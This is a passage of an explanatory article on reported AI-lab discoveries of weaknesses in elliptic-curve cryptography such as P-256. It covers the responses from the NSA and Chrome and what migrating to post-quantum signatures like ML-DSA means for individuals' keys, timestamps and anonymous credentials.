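The next day, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of military and intelligence systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. In a separate statement, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also called for a faster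 change (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

A day later, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027, the browser will no longer trust certificate authorities whose keys use P-256 and will show a full-page warning on sites that depend on one. A site's own key may still use P-256, though Google urges owners to change it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Chrome sperrt ab März Zertifikate mit P-256-CA*, notes that Google cites only "increased urgency" and does not link the change to the AI companies' findings.

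On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics" and have always existed, so no software patch can remove them. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results.

### What the companies have withheld

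Neither the companies nor the agencies have said which algorithms are affected, how much weaker they are, or what an attack would cost. The companies are also keeping their methods and exact discovery dates secret. Outsiders cannot test this result as they tested the attack on HAWK, so the public has had to rely on indirect evidence.

Valsorda's evidence is the NSA's list of algorithms that operators should look for. The list includes Ed25519's family of signatures and every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, so it also covers P-256. RSA isn't on it, and the NSA still accepts RSA and P-384 for now. He concluded from this that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

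Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew a less confident conclusion from the same list. The NSA's earlier guidance already required P-384 or RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would have expected that list without any new attack. He thought the agency might simply have realized that AI is getting better at mathematics and that government systems take many years to change. Some former officials similarly told Johnson (2026, *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*) that the moves were more about future uncertainty than a current break.

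Hurst's explanation fits most of the list, but one detail counts against it. Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?* that the earlier guidance also ruled out 2,048-bit RSA keys, which experts had rated as weaker than P-256. The new advisory leaves those keys off the list and allows them for old equipment, but makes no such exception for P-256. Garrett acknowledges that there may be an innocent reason. Some old software can handle only 2,048-bit RSA, while nearly everything that handles P-256 may also handle P-384.

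Most of the evidence since then favors Valsorda. Hurst wrote before Google singled out P-256. According to Petersson, Mozilla's cryptographers don't know the details but understand that there has been a substantial advance using ordinary computers, and they describe a possible "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers use that word differently from other people. They call a scheme broken if any method beats the security its designers promised, even if that method needs too much computation to be practical.

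The most important question for Anna is when somebody could use the weakness against her. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", but saw no immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Tsai also quotes Marin Ivezic, a writer on post-quantum security, who hasn't seen the work but whose sources expected the lab to need at least six months to demonstrate the attack. If his sources are right, the first demonstration would come around June 2027, but another laboratory or government could be working on its own schedule.

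### Whose key an attacker would choose first

If an attack is possible but expensive, few criminals would pay to attack one private person's key when a certificate authority's key lets them impersonate anyone. Chrome's plan fits this pattern, since it stops trusting the authorities' P-256 keys but not those of individual sites. Anna's greatest risk may therefore come from the issuer of her identity wallet or the company that vouches for her name on a photo. An attacker with the issuer's signing key could certify his own key as hers.

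Anna can't prevent this by changing her own key. Hurst explains that adding a new, stronger authority to a program's trust list doesn't help while the old one remains, because the program will still accept forged certificates that appear to come from the old one. Ben's software has to remove the old authority, which breaks every genuine certificate that depends on it.

A cheap attack would threaten individual keys too, in different ways:

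- A thief who obtained a website's list of passkey public keys could calculate the signing keys and log in as its users. Until now such a list has been nearly worthless to thieves.
- An impostor who calculated Anna's Signal key would still need the server to deliver his messages as hers, so he would also have to control her account or the server. Signal and iMessage have added post-quantum protection against eavesdroppers, but they still rely on elliptic curves to establish who is writing.
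- A forger could sign a document or photo as Anna without anyone's cooperation, because Ben's software checks only the file and the key.

### Old signatures and trusted timestamps

A login signature matters for a few seconds, so an attack invented in 2028 can't affect a login in 2026. But people check signatures on documents and photos years later. Suppose Anna signs a statement with a P-256 key in 2026, and forging such signatures becomes practical in 2028. A forger can then sign a different statement as Anna and date it 2026. A reader can't tell from the signatures alone which statement is real, and revoking Anna's key doesn't help unless the reader knows which signature came first.

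A trusted timestamp can settle this. Anna's software sends a hash of the signed file to a timestamp service, which adds the current time and signs the result. If the service did this in 2027, Ben knows that Anna's signature existed a year before anyone could forge one. The timestamp must cover the signature as well as the statement, because otherwise a forger could timestamp a statement now and sign it as Anna later.

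But if the timestamping service signed with P-256, the forger could create a false timestamp too. Adding a new timestamp with a stronger algorithm before the old one fails prevents this, and Europe's formats for long-term electronic signatures already support it. A different approach relies only on hashes, which the disclosed weaknesses are not known to affect. In 1995 the company Surety began printing a weekly hash in The New York Times that covered all the records its customers had submitted. To backdate a record, a forger would have to change the copies of the newspaper in libraries.

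Timestamps work only if people know roughly when forgery became possible, and the labs are withholding the dates of their discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI also warn that American labs are not the only ones doing this research. Uncertainty about the date helps dishonest signers. A mayor who regrets a statement she signed could claim that someone had calculated her private key, and an expert could no longer call that absurd. A timestamp from well before December 2026 would greatly weaken her excuse.

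### Keys that can't change their algorithm

Software can switch to a new algorithm with an update, but many personal keys are stored in chips. Petersson notes that Yubico can't update a YubiKey's firmware after making it. When researchers found a flaw in older YubiKeys' chips in 2024, owners who wanted a complete fix had to buy new ones. They will have to do so again for post-quantum signatures. YubiKeys with recent firmware support P-384, but Anna usually can't choose it because each website's operator decides which algorithms to accept.

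Garrett raises the same problem for TPMs, the security chips in most laptops. Most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. Laptop owners could keep using a possibly weak key inside the chip, or move to a stronger key stored on the laptop's disk, where malware could copy it. He estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, the key in the chip is the safer choice. But nobody has published the cost of breaking P-256, so he can't say which is better.

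Today, people trying to impersonate an ordinary person like Anna steal passwords, trick phone companies or clone voices, and her passkeys still protect her against much of that. Replacing a passkey with a password because of the NSA's warning would make her less safe.

### Signatures that are 38 times as long

The main replacement is ML-DSA, which NIST made a standard in 2024. It rests on a different problem. Anna's phone picks a list of small secret numbers, s, and a list of small random errors, e. It then uses a public grid of numbers, G, to calculate

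t = Gs + e

with the arithmetic wrapping around at 8,380,417. G and t form the public key. Without the errors, anyone could find s by solving ordinary simultaneous equations. With them, no published method is practical, even on a quantum computer.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on P-256 | 33 bytes | 64 bytes | 97 bytes |
| ECDSA on P-384 | 49 bytes | 96 bytes | 145 bytes |
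| ML-DSA-44, the smallest version | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 3,732 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87, which the NSA requires | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 7,219 bytes |

An extra 2,356 bytes hardly matters for a photo or voice note, but the added size is a bigger problem for text. A Content Credentials record with two certificates, each containing a public key and a signature, would need about 9,900 bytes of keys and signatures with ML-DSA-44, compared with about 260 with P-256. Hiding that record in a post would add nearly ten thousand invisible characters.

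Longer signatures would also be a problem for phone calls. The US system for signing caller numbers uses P-256, and each signature takes up 86 characters of the record that travels with the call. An ML-DSA-44 signature would take 3,227 characters, more than fits in a typical internet packet. Merkle tree certificates, which Chrome plans to support early next year, save space on the web by having the authority sign one hash for a large batch of certificates, much as auditors sign one for Signal's key log. A site in a batch of four million sends only 22 other hashes, or 704 bytes. This works because browsers can fetch the signed hashes in advance. Ben's phone could do the same for a few large issuers, but not easily for each of his friends.

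ML-DSA is also younger than elliptic curves, so experts have had less time to attack it. For this reason, Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's haste. The concern has precedent, because SIKE, another candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. One precaution is to sign with both an old and a new scheme, so that a forger has to break both. The latest version of OpenSSH, a widely used login tool, already supports this with a key type that combines ML-DSA-44 with Ed25519.

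### Moving people to new keys

Governments had started moving to post-quantum cryptography before the December warnings. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) ordered US federal agencies in June to speed up their plans. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Britain has kept its timetable, under which large and critical organizations should complete their most important work by the start of 2031.

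Individuals depend on the companies that run their systems to adopt new signatures. Each website has to accept the new signatures before a user can replace their passkey there, and one person may have a dozen passkeys. Thiers (2026), in *Passkeys in the post-quantum era*, adds that passkeys also rely on certificates, secure channels and small chips that must all change. Messengers can update billions of phones at once, but if they give everyone a new identity key, every contact's safety number could change in the same week, making it easier for an impostor to introduce their own key unnoticed.

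Anna can prevent this by signing her new key with her old one. Ben's phone already trusts the old key, so it can accept the new one without asking him to do anything. This works only until an attacker can forge the old key's signature, because he could then introduce his own key as Anna's new one. People who haven't switched keys by then will have to confirm their keys again in person or through an official identity check.

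### Why anonymous credentials are harder to replace

ML-DSA can already replace ordinary elliptic-curve signatures. Personhood credentials have no ready substitute, because if Anna showed two websites the same signature from her credential's issuer, they could match it and recognize her.

Elliptic curves make this fairly easy because their points add up in simple ways. In some schemes, Anna's phone can combine the issuer's signature with fresh random numbers, so each website sees something different but can still confirm that the signature is genuine. Many of the most compact schemes use pairings, an extra operation on special curves that lets a website check how hidden numbers relate to one another. Valsorda points out that pairing-based cryptography is also on the NSA's list and mostly uses curves about as strong as P-256.

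ML-DSA mixes its arithmetic with hashing and rounding, which removes these shortcuts. Anna's phone would instead have to prove in zero knowledge that it had run the whole signature check correctly. Proofs that rely only on hashes can do this, but they tend to be larger and slower. Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat, then at Google, designed one in 2024 for IDs that governments sign with P-256. If the curve fails, it should still protect the holder's privacy, but an attacker could forge the government's signature and prove that he holds an ID no government issued. NIST's finished post-quantum standards cover key agreement and ordinary signatures, but not anonymous credentials.

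In the simple design described earlier, the issuer publishes a list of keys of the form P = sB, and Anna's pseudonym on a forum is N = sV. An attacker who can solve the discrete logarithm problem could take any key on the list, calculate the secret number s, and open accounts in that person's place. Replacing the secret numbers would stop him, but it would also change everyone's pseudonyms, so each forum would have to link the old pseudonyms to the new ones while the old proofs were still reliable.

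The attacker could also use s to calculate each key's pseudonym on every forum and dating site, and so find out which accounts have the same owner. If the issuer had recorded who owned each key, the attacker could name the accounts' owners. Replacing the credentials would protect new accounts, but anyone who had kept the old lists could still identify the owners of existing ones.
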